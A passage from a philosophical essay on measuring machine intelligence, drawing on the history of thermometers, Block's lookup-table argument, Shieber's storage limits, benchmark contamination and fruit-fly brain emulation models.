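Their argument about measurement is better than the one about imitation. Turing's game tests for the absence of a difference between two players, and they object that such an experiment cannot measure partial progress. The Wrights' balance gave a number for every wing, including the bad ones, which helped the brothers decide what to try next. Experimenters who run the Turing test now report how often each system passes for a human, but that number measures resemblance to humans, rather like a count of how often each wing was mistaken for a gull's.

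The history is more complicated than Hayes and Ford suggest. They cite Lilienthal's gliders as copies of bird anatomy, yet the Wrights began with Lilienthal's measurements, which were sound for wings like his. Copying birds was one way to collect the first useful data. The success of aeroplanes shows that being built differently from a bird doesn't settle whether a machine flies, but it doesn't prove that engineers can have the same success with intelligence. If intelligence is also a functional property, like being a pump, then being built differently from a brain doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent. Somebody who thinks that intelligence requires feelings or a living body will deny that the cases are alike, and aeroplanes can't prove them wrong.

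Mind Hacks' *Dijkstra on thinking machines* (2005) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark, from a 1984 lecture, that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". We know what submarines do, but English speakers happen not to call it swimming, although they do say that aeroplanes fly. Russian has one verb for both swimming and sailing, so Russian speakers use the same word for what a submarine does and what a fish does. This difference in wording doesn't reflect any difference in what Russian and English speakers know about submarines.

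Dijkstra is right about disputes in which people agree on everything except the word. The dispute about Claude is only partly like that, because people do not yet know what it will do in untried conditions or how it arrives at its answers. People also expect more of something called "intelligent" than of something said to swim. A sailor who decides that his submarine swims does not expect anything new of it. But if I hear that a new colleague is intelligent, I expect her to cope with many things nobody has mentioned, and people who hear the word applied to a machine will probably expect the same. It would be safer to argue about those expectations directly than about the word. That requires a way to measure what the machine can do, and temperature is a better guide to this than flight.

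### Thermometers before a theory of heat

People could tell hot from cold without instruments, and they built thermometers more than two centuries before they had a satisfactory theory of heat. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed how they did this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

The first instruments, called thermoscopes, were closed vessels in which air or a liquid expanded as it got warmer. They had no numbers on them, but they were good enough to show that water freezes and boils at remarkably constant temperatures (Eronen and Romeijn, 2020, *Philosophy of science and the formalization of psychological theory*). Instrument makers could then mark these two points and divide the distance between them into degrees.

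The two points were less fixed than they seemed. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo's summary of Chang's book, reports that the Royal Society set up a committee in 1776 because even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in the boiling point they gave for water. Air pressure was one cause, and the manner of boiling seemed to matter too. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before boiling explosively. Experimenters eventually found that steam at standard pressure was a steadier reference than boiling water. Chang writes that if good fixed points don't occur naturally, "they must be manufactured".

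Temperatures between the two points were harder to establish. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water that all read 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, if any, an experimenter would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, and measuring that would require a thermometer the experimenter already trusted.

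Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. In general, we want to know a quantity X that we can't observe, so we observe another quantity, Y, and use a law that gives X as a function of Y. We can't test the law by experiment, because the test would require values of X that we did not get from the law. *Discourse on measurement* raises the same problem about what justifies saying that a rise from 30°F to 31°F is the same amount of change as a fall from 45°F to 44°F. Chisholm's man with the barrel of apples had a similar problem, since he needed good apples to find the mark of a good apple.

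De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts at the freezing and boiling points should produce a mixture exactly halfway between them. On his scale water boiled at 80, so a true thermometer should read 40. Mercury gave 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his reasoning assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and the English chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption. Dalton and many others thought of heat as a fluid called caloric, and different versions of the caloric theory implied different temperatures for De Luc's mixtures. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used another version to argue that air was the true standard.

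Physicists later abandoned caloric. Anyone who had refused to trust a thermometer until a theory of heat justified it would have had to rely on one of several false theories.

### Agreement instead of proof

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter, made more progress in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers agreed with each other, rather than trying to prove that any of them gave the true temperature. He argued that if a type of instrument gives true readings, all instruments of that type must at least give the same reading in the same circumstances, a requirement Chang calls comparability. Regnault tested mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass, and the NYU notes reproduce his results. The table shows how far each one read above or below an air thermometer, in degrees Celsius.

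| Air thermometer reads | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

Two mercury thermometers that had agreed perfectly at 100 degrees were 6.5 degrees apart by 350. Regnault then compared thermometers filled with air at different densities, and at about 340 degrees they differed by only 0.29. Gases in general agreed less well, since another gas he tried differed from air by nearly 3 degrees at about 320. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100.

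The test relies on very little theory, but it does need one assumption, which Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property cannot have two different values in the same situation. Neither logic nor experience proves this. Agreement also does not guarantee truth, because all air thermometers might be wrong in the same way. And two types of instrument could have passed the test and still disagreed with each other, leaving Regnault no way to choose between them. His air apparatus even contained a mercury thermometer, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate because so little air was involved and because mercury and air thermometers agree well at low temperatures.

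People had even less reason to trust their measurements at extreme temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, though he had no good reason to think that clay shrinks evenly. His critics preferred other methods, but the NYU notes quote Chang as saying that these were as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". At the cold end, Claude Pouillet used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical one to find the freezing point of mercury. Nobody had fully justified any of them at such temperatures, but they all gave about −40°C. It would have been a strange coincidence for them to agree if each had been wrong in a different way.

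A theory that could say what the instruments were measuring came only afterwards. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that didn't depend on how any particular substance expands. He proposed one in 1848, based on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, and revised it in the light of James Joule's work on the conversion of heat into work. On the revised scale, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio between the heat an ideal engine takes in at the hotter one and the heat it gives out at the colder one:

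T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

The ratio for steam and melting ice is about 373 to 273. An ideal engine that took 373 units of heat from the steam would turn 100 of them into work and pass 273 on to the ice. Nobody can build such an engine, so Joule and Thomson had to connect the scale to real gases by experiment. Air thermometers turned out to follow the scale closely, which explained why Regnault had been right to prefer them.

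Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, which interviewed him about it, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the outcome of the inquiry to correct that starting point. Scientists used sensations of warmth to justify the first thermoscopes, then used the thermometers developed from them to correct those sensations. If scientists had defined temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, Regnault would have had nothing to investigate. He could doubt mercury thermometers only because he thought a thermometer could get the temperature wrong.

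### Whether intelligence can follow the same path

If temperature is the model, we can start measuring intelligence before we have a theory of it. Laura Bringmann and Markus Eronen, in *Heating up the measurement debate* (2016), drew lessons for psychologists from the history of temperature. One is that measurement in physics, too, depended on people refining their concepts as they went along. Psychologists can therefore proceed without a finished theory, but they have reason to keep revising the concept and the test together. Eronen and Romeijn found that psychologists had hardly done this, and they blame statistics for part of the problem, since standard methods can produce "significant" results even when nobody has worked out what the concept means. They also think that psychology lacks a broad range of agreed phenomena, comparable to the freezing of water, that could constrain its theories.

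In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner tried to measure the strength of sensations and met the same circularity as the makers of thermometers. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, regards his work as a first successful step in a longer process. But Fechner got started by assuming that human beings share a physiology, which we can't assume when comparing a person with a language model.

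Eronen has since become more doubtful, arguing in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (2024) that a reading measures something only if that thing helps to cause the reading, as heat makes mercury rise. Psychologists usually can't show this. For example, patients report "impaired concentration" when their mind goes blank, when intrusive thoughts interrupt them and when they drift off the topic. These probably have different causes and effects, so there may be no single thing for a questionnaire about concentration to measure. If "intelligence" is like this, it violates the principle of single value, and refining the instruments will not make them converge.

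He still thinks such scores can be useful. A barometer helps to predict storms without causing them, and intelligence tests help to predict how people will do at school. An AI benchmark could be useful in the same way even if nobody knew what it measured. But a correlation may not hold when conditions change. If you carry a barometer up a mountain, its reading falls even if no storm is coming.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people who evaluate AI systems often rely on ad hoc benchmarks with no coherent theory behind them. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes fixed points based on how quickly and accurately a system solves problems of the kind that psychologists have long used to test people. Fixed points were useful in thermometry because water boiled at the same temperature for everyone, once experimenters had learned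 how to boil it consistently. Test problems may not be fixed in this way, because one that is hard for people may be trivial for a machine.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) responds to that objection by arguing that people and AI systems tend to make errors on the same items, provided the items' difficulty is estimated well. This is encouraging for putting both on one scale, but it falls well short of what Regnault demanded. The readings of mercury and water thermometers also correlate strongly between 25 and 100 degrees, yet the water thermometer reads 26 when the mercury one reads 50.

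Thermometers also have an advantage that no intelligence test has. Heat flows between a thermometer and the bath it sits in until both are at the same temperature. This happens whatever the bath contains, so a thermometer calibrated in water also works in oil. No similar process occurs between a test and the system that takes it, so even if psychologists had excellent evidence that a test measures intelligence in people, they would need new evidence that it measures the same thing in a machine.

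The most important difference is that people suspect imitation in the case of machine intelligence but not in the case of heat or flight. A body that melts ice, burns skin and reads 100 on every kind of thermometer is hot, and nobody suspects it of only behaving as if it were. An aeroplane that stays up all afternoon is flying. But people who accept that a machine has answered every question intelligently still wonder whether it is intelligent, because they can imagine it producing those answers without any intelligence.

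## A machine that looks up every answer in a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would answer every question sensibly but have no intelligence. He used it to argue against the view that intelligence is only a matter of what a system can do. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else.

Block began by giving his opponents the best definition he could. Turing's test relies on human judges, but a program like ELIZA can fool them, and they may reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seems strange. So Block left out the judges and assumed that someone could say, without circularity, which replies are sensible. He then defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose a capacity rather than a tendency because people who are paralysed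 or pretending to be stupid can still think. The usual counterexamples to behaviourism don't refute this definition. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of sequences of sentences that people could type in an hour is finite, though enormous. Some of these sequences are conversations in which everything one of the speakers types is sensible. To build the machine, a very large team of programmers lists all of these conversations and records them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and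 C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

In a smaller version of the table, the programmers choose one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each possible response, and so on, so the conversations form a branching tree. To make the machine sound like one person, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) adds that they would have to record how long she would take to reply, since she would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

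The machine can pass any behavioural test of up to an hour, because the programmers have prepared a sensible reply to anything the interrogator can type. For a longer test they would need more tape. Yet Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that somebody else has thought of. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. So the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to reply sensibly, and on the behaviourist's definition it is intelligent.

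Block concluded that the definition is wrong and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he called psychologism. It does not imply that intelligent beings must work as we do. He imagines us meeting Martians, trading with them and enjoying their films, then discovering that their minds work quite differently from ours. Denying their intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism", he says. He denies that the table machine is intelligent because of the particular way it works, not because it differs from a brain. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, reports that Block now holds that only biological organisms have minds like ours. The table argument doesn't support that, because the machine would be no more intelligent if its programmers had stored the table in neurons.

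The lookup-table machine is the best case against the claim that building a system differently from a brain tells us nothing about its intelligence. The claim still holds if it means that a difference alone doesn't show whether the system is intelligent. But if Block is right, at least one kind of construction does show that a system is not intelligent.

### How large the table would have to be

Block knew that nobody could build his machine. He supposed, rather arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

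The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, used the size of the table to defend Turing's test. He started from an estimate that the universe can store at most 10^120 bits of information, and generously rounded it up to 10^200. If a table needs at least one bit for each thing the judge might say, it can cover no more than 10^200 possibilities. English carries about five bits of information per word, as if a speaker had 32 equally likely choices each time. The judge can therefore say 32^n different things in n words, and the table runs out when

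32^n = 10^200

which gives an n of about 133. Shieber rounds this to 140 words, less than a minute of talk. The result hardly depends on the details. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, 150 words would allow 10^150 inputs, far more than the original bound of 10^120.

In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) based his calculations on storing one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across. He also allowed for signal travel time, since a reply stored at the far side of the universe would arrive billions of years late. He assumed that the judge speaks at 200 words a minute.

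| Size of the store | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| Ten times the radius of the universe, ignoring signal time | 37.2 seconds |
| The largest store that could reply in time | about 27 seconds |
| The Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A bigger store adds so little because each extra second of talk multiplies the number of possible inputs by about 100,000.

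So any machine that can really keep up a conversation has to compress, which means using the same parts to handle many different remarks. In McDermott's example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A complete table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, while a program that stores the name and retrieves it when asked needs only one.

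Shieber therefore amends the behaviourist's definition. A system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He argues that a judge can establish this from a sample, as a pollster does with voters. If a machine can deal sensibly with fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, the chance that it will deal sensibly with more than three-quarters of a random sample of 1,000 is less than one in 10^27.

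The weak point here is the random sample, because real judges ask much the same things. Most interrogators in the GPT-4.5 experiment made small talk, and the median game had only eight messages. If an interrogator wrote four of those, with ten words in each, there would be about 10^60 possible inputs. A store the size of the Earth, at a terabit per cubic centimetre, would hold only about 10^39 bits, so a complete table is impossible even for a chat this short. But a partial table of answers to popular questions may be possible, and it could do much better against such interrogators than against random remarks.

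The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if physics rules out the table, it may allow some other way for a machine to simulate intelligence without having any. Passing a long and varied test is good evidence that a machine does more than store its replies, but it doesn't show what else the machine does.

### Possible in principle

Block replies to arguments about size that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents say that intelligence is nothing more than a certain capacity. Since that is a claim about a concept, we can refute it by coherently describing something that has the capacity but lacks intelligence. In an online discussion, an account in Block's name, NedBlock (2010), wrote that the machine is of course impossible, "but that is OK because the point is a conceptual one".

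Shieber agrees that the idea of the lookup-table machine shows that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. He claims only that passing is extremely strong evidence of intelligence in a universe like ours, which is the more useful claim for somebody judging an actual machine.

Block had also anticipated the amended definition. He credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with pressing a version of it at a conference in 1978, and he replied that anyone who adopts it has conceded his point. A ban on exponential storage or search is a condition on what happens inside the machine, and psychologism is the view that such conditions matter. Block is right that the amendment concedes this, but Shieber argues that a conversation can still be enough. Given the limits on storage, we can work out from the conversation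 alone that the machine isn't a complete table.

Dennett had deeper doubts about the whole exercise. He compared it to asking physicists whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron but lacked a magnet's internal alignment. They would have more important things to worry about than its name, because their theory depends on the two going together. Similarly, he thought the logical possibility of a mindless machine with perfect conversation matters little if, in our world, only a thinking agent will ever converse like that. This is a good reason not to use Block's machine as a guide to real ones. The behaviourist's definition still fails, but Dennett did not think science needed definitions that hold in every conceivable world.

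He also questioned the verdict itself, because it is often intelligent to work out answers in advance. Navigators find their position with tables that somebody computed before they sailed. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night preparing witty replies to things people might say, we might be disappointed, but the wit would still be his. Block can agree with most of this, because he says that the intelligence in the machine's replies is real but belongs to the programmers who wrote its table, whereas Wilde would have written his own.

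### How much theory the verdict needs

Block doesn't define intelligence, and he argues that he doesn't need to. We could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one. Particularists argue this way, starting from a case that seems clearer than any rule. If Block knows that his machine isn't intelligent, the definition-first principle is false.

He thinks the machine lacks a "richness" of information processing. He wishes he could say what this richness is, and suggests that it may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He also says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers. His verdict therefore rests on the judgement that such simple processing is not thinking.

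McDermott says that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts it, but he does not. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results. For example, a program that squares whole numbers up to 100 can become a list of a hundred squares. Suppose that cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and that another program converts it in the same way into a table for conversations of up to an hour, without anyone thinking up the replies one by one. McDermott argues that if we would say that the original program has mental states, we should say the same of the table, which is only an optimised version of it that can converse for no more than an hour.

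The list of squares suggests a different conclusion. It gives the right answers, but the multiplying happened when somebody compiled the list, not when we read it. McDermott could reply that we should compare a person with the table as a whole, not with the trivial program that searches it. Examining the example more closely probably won't help people who are unsure about this.

Pelczar goes further than McDermott. He describes a body in which surgeons have replaced the brain with a computer running an enormous Excel workbook. The computer looks up each pattern of signals from the senses, sends the muscles the signals in the next cell, and opens the sheet indicated in the third cell. Pelczar argues that what happens between a brain's inputs and outputs makes no difference to whether there is a mind, so this body would have one. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to Block on different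 grounds. It accepts that his machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing.

Pelczar needs a substantial theory of the mind to overrule the ordinary judgement about the table, while Block needs very little theory to rely on it. But that judgement is clear only for a system that does nothing except look things up. People also retrieve some answers from memory, and hardly any adult works out seven times eight from scratch. Block suggests a hybrid machine with fewer stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks, which might do as well as an ordinary bored person. McDermott replies that devising tricks good enough to shrink the table substantially would amount to serious AI research. A machine stops merely retrieving answers somewhere between the full table and a program with general rules for handling names, arithmetic and grammar. We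 can't tell from Block's example where that happens, or whether intelligence begins at the same point. To find out, we would need at least a partial explanation of how intelligent behaviour comes about.

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before Claude did, so Claude can't have looked up the proof. The mathematician who regards Claude as merely clever may still think that the process behind the proof was too poor to count as intelligence, but he can't support that view with Block's judgement that the lookup table isn't intelligent.

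### When the answers are in the training data

No language model can be a complete table. Take one with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, each stored in 16 bits. It holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which by Shieber's method is enough for separate replies to every input of at most eight words. The 2026 *Nature* comment on human-level machine intelligence also dismisses the idea that language models just look up their answers. (The objection that they only predict text is a different one.)

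A table for a single published test, however, is tiny. The answer key to 1,000 four-option questions takes up 250 bytes. The internet text that developers use to train language models may include a benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. Shieber's argument does not rule this out, because it relies on a judge who might say any of an astronomical number of things, and a benchmark has the same questions every time.

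Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions, and that it can solve a share a of the others. Its score will be

score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of a test's questions and can solve 60 per cent of the rest scores 72 per cent. A model that has memorised nothing and can solve 72 per cent of the questions gets the same score. Anyone who uses that score to predict how the models will do on new problems will overestimate the first one by 12 points.

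The tester can write new questions of the same kind after the developers have finished training. The first model's score would then drop from 72 to 60 per cent, and the tester could calculate that it had memorised (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 30 per cent, of the old ones. This assumes that the new questions are no harder than the old, which the tester can partly check by giving both sets to people who have seen neither. Searching the training text for copies of the questions is less reliable, even when developers allow it, because a model may have learnt an answer from a paraphrase or a translation.

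The tester doesn't need a definition of intelligence for this, only the distinction between recalling an answer and working it out, and a supply of questions whose answers the model can't have seen. But some questions are newer than others. If a question differs from a published one only in its numbers, a model might answer it by recalling the method and filling in the new numbers, much as McDermott's program fills in Pradeep's name. Teachers hope their pupils will do the same, and few people would call it cheating.

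How different the new questions should be depends on what the tester wants to find out. An engineer who wants to use Claude to check bridges will learn little from textbook problems with the numbers changed, unless her bridges are like the ones in the textbook. She should use problems that differ from the published ones at least as much as her bridges do, and she needs to know a good deal about bridges to judge how much they differ.

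## Copying a brain without understanding it

A lookup table can give the right answers, but it arrives at them in a way that no person does. A good enough working copy of somebody's brain would arrive at its answers just as the original does, and we would have the same reason to call it intelligent as the original. We could do so even if nobody knew what intelligence was or how a brain produces it.

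Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out what making such a copy would involve. They wrote this roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists, computer scientists and other specialists. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator runs programs written for another machine by reproducing that machine's workings in software.

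A simulation, by contrast, only has to match the outward results. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by two rules. The first gives its next state from its present state, x(t), and its inputs, I. The second gives its output, O, from its state:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A copy emulates the system if its rule for moving from one state to the next is the same as f, apart from how the states are labelled. Block's table might match everything a person types for an hour, but it wouldn't emulate that person's brain, because searching a tape is a different rule.

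### From slices to software

Technicians would probably have to preserve the brain, cut it into sections and image each one finely enough to show nerve fibres 50 nanometres across. Software would then trace the cells through the images, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another), identify each type of cell and estimate how it responds to signals. Finally, a computer would run the resulting model with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings.

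The builders would have to choose how much detail to include. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in broad terms, as in early AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | The average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels of the cell membrane |
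| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7–10 | Also proteins, their structure and location, and eventually single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Most people at the workshop expected a model between levels 4 and 6 to be enough. A model of every molecule would need little new theory, because physicists understand basic mechanics well, but it might need more computing power than anyone could build. A model at level 1 would need far less computing power, but its builders would have to know what each part of the brain computes. So understanding and computing power can partly replace each other.

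Sandberg and Bostrom think that builders of a brain emulation could manage with a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect each other. They wouldn't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, and they might finish without learning how the parts produce intelligence. This assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler model can capture. Engineers can predict what a laser will do without following each atom in it, but in turbulent water small eddies keep changing the large ones. If brains are like turbulent water, no model that leaves out the small parts will be an emulation.

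### A photocopy of a page in braille

The argument against copying a brain without a theory is that the builders would still have to know which of its features matter. A photocopier can copy a page in a language that nobody in the office reads, but its designers had to know that the dark marks matter and the weight of the paper doesn't. If the page is in braille, the machine produces a blank sheet, because it doesn't reproduce raised dots.

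Any software copy leaves out the brain's weight and wetness. It may also leave out hormones, the shapes of the cells or the direct electrical contacts between some neurons. The builders must decide which omissions matter, and an omission matters only if what they want to reproduce depends on it. To reproduce intelligence, they apparently need to know what intelligence depends on, which is a large part of explaining it.

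Sandberg and Bostrom concede some of this. They call the choice of relevant properties "a crucial issue" and say that nobody could emulate a brain without some understanding of how it functions, because researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant. They also point out that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone emulating an old computer can ignore its electronics if the goal is to do arithmetic, but may have to model them in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect.

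The builders could avoid choosing what to keep by keeping everything. An atom-for-atom duplicate of a brain would include whatever intelligence depends on, even if nobody knew what that was. This answers the argument in principle, but it doesn't help anyone with a limited budget.

The builders could also proceed by trial and error, leaving something out and checking whether the copy still behaves like the original. They wouldn't need an explanation of intelligence to do this, but they would need to know what to check. A copy that had lost the ability to form new memories might seem normal in an hour's conversation with an old friend. To notice the loss, a tester would have to think of coming back the next day. So the builders need a justified way to measure how well the copy works, even if they can do without a definition of intelligence.

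The builders must also decide how closely the copy has to match the brain. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until two nearly identical copies behave quite differently. No copy of a brain could therefore match the original's behaviour for ever. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting a copy whose errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise, since the original might then have behaved the same way. This is a good standard because the builders could apply it without any view about intelligence, although it may be much stricter than necessary.

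Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, doubt that anyone can properly define emulating human abilities. By "emulate" they mean matching or exceeding what people can do, so their argument covers more than copied brains. They point out that real computers make errors and only approximate the ideal machines of Turing's mathematics. They add that nobody can prove the Church–Turing thesis, the assumption that those ideal machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure a person could follow. People may also have abilities that aren't step-by-step procedures, such as the intuition that Turing thought mathematicians use, and without a description of an ability, nobody can check that a machine has reproduced it.

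Their fourth obstacle is a proof that no finite number of questions can establish what a sealed box computes. Suppose a box is meant to tell even numbers from odd ones, and it answers correctly for a thousand numbers. A box that is wrong about just one other number would pass the same test, and this remains true however many numbers you test.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that we can't be certain, and it applies just as well to a child who has learnt about even numbers. Maguire and colleagues accept that a well-designed test can justify great confidence. They still call emulation a useless idea, and would rather ask how hard it is for machines to simulate particular abilities. That judgement seems too harsh, at least for copied brains. A tester who knows how the builders made the copy can examine its internal workings as well as its answers. However, that knowledge helps only if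 the builders copied the right features, and the best evidence on whether they can comes from flies.

### The fruit fly

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of an adult fruit fly's brain with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They took the connections from FlyWire, a map made from electron microscope images, and used predictions of the chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits the others.

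Every neuron in the model follows the same two equations. Its voltage, v, rests at −52 millivolts, and its input, g, fades within a few milliseconds:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises the g of each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. An inhibitory neuron lowers it by the same amount. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to −52. By these figures, a resting neuron will fire if signals reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

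Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275, and took the rest from earlier research or from the map. They chose 0.275 so that steady activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, electrical contacts, hunger and other internal states, and the slower chemical signals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave. Its neurons are also completely silent until something stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly.

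Even so, most of the model's predictions were correct. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would activate MN9, and 10 of them did make the flies extend the proboscis. It had predicted that the other 95 would do nothing, but 4 of them had an effect. Predicting "nothing" every time would have been correct for about 87 per cent of the types, so the model's 95 per cent was only a modest improvement. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, or 84 per cent without these 106.

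Some of the model's successes were surprising. Other researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar, and experiments with flies confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted which of two groups of neurons in the antennae would strongly activate a neuron involved in grooming, although both groups connect to it directly. The details of the wiring mattered. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths of the connections, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in 1 of 100 simulations, whereas before they had activated it in all of them.

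Nobody had given the model a theory of feeding or grooming, so its successes support Sandberg and Bostrom. But several of its failures came from features it left out. A type of neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model this has no effect, because the second neuron is already silent. Shiu and colleagues also had to make choices that the scan didn't settle. Glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly's neurons, and they assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

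### What the wiring left out

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues extended the approach to a fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and connected the model to a simulated body. They used the same parameter values as Shiu and colleagues. Of 15 pathways whose function was already known, 7 worked correctly. The signal that makes a fly jump away from danger stopped before the last neuron, because in a real fly it reaches that neuron partly through an electrical contact that the map doesn't show. The signal reached the neuron once the researchers added a connection by hand.

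Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine arenas, but only 18 per cent when they shuffled which neurons connected to which. The researchers themselves had written the rule that turns the fly towards or away from a smell, and the network mainly supplied a number for how attractive the smell was. When they disabled the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, the fly reached none of the three sources in a test arena. They then replaced the missing signal with a constant, 1.44, and the fly reached all three in every run, so for this task a single number could replace the output of 4,608 neurons.

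In the model, any odour also activated far too many Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode smells: 68 per cent of them, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. Minnick and colleagues corrected this by reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its strength. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) instead made 44 neurons of the same class inhibit their neighbours rather than excite them. This left too few Kenyon cells active, and Asis then multiplied the strength of another set of connections by eight.

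With these changes and a learning rule he added himself, the model learnt to avoid a smell. After 30 pairings of the smell with a simulated punishment, the response of the neurons that promote approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 signals per second, while their response to an unpunished smell changed little. But the altered model fully reproduced only 8 of 13 results from the original.

The two repairs can't both be right about how a fly's brain works, and perhaps neither is. The researchers knew that something was missing because other people had measured how Kenyon cells behave in living flies, not because a scan showed it. So the argument about relevant features is correct in practice, but the knowledge the researchers needed was about neurons and particular behaviours. They got this far without a theory of intelligence. It is hard to say whether the same would be true of the human brain, which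 has about 86 billion neurons, because much less is known about what most of them do.

### Simulated rain

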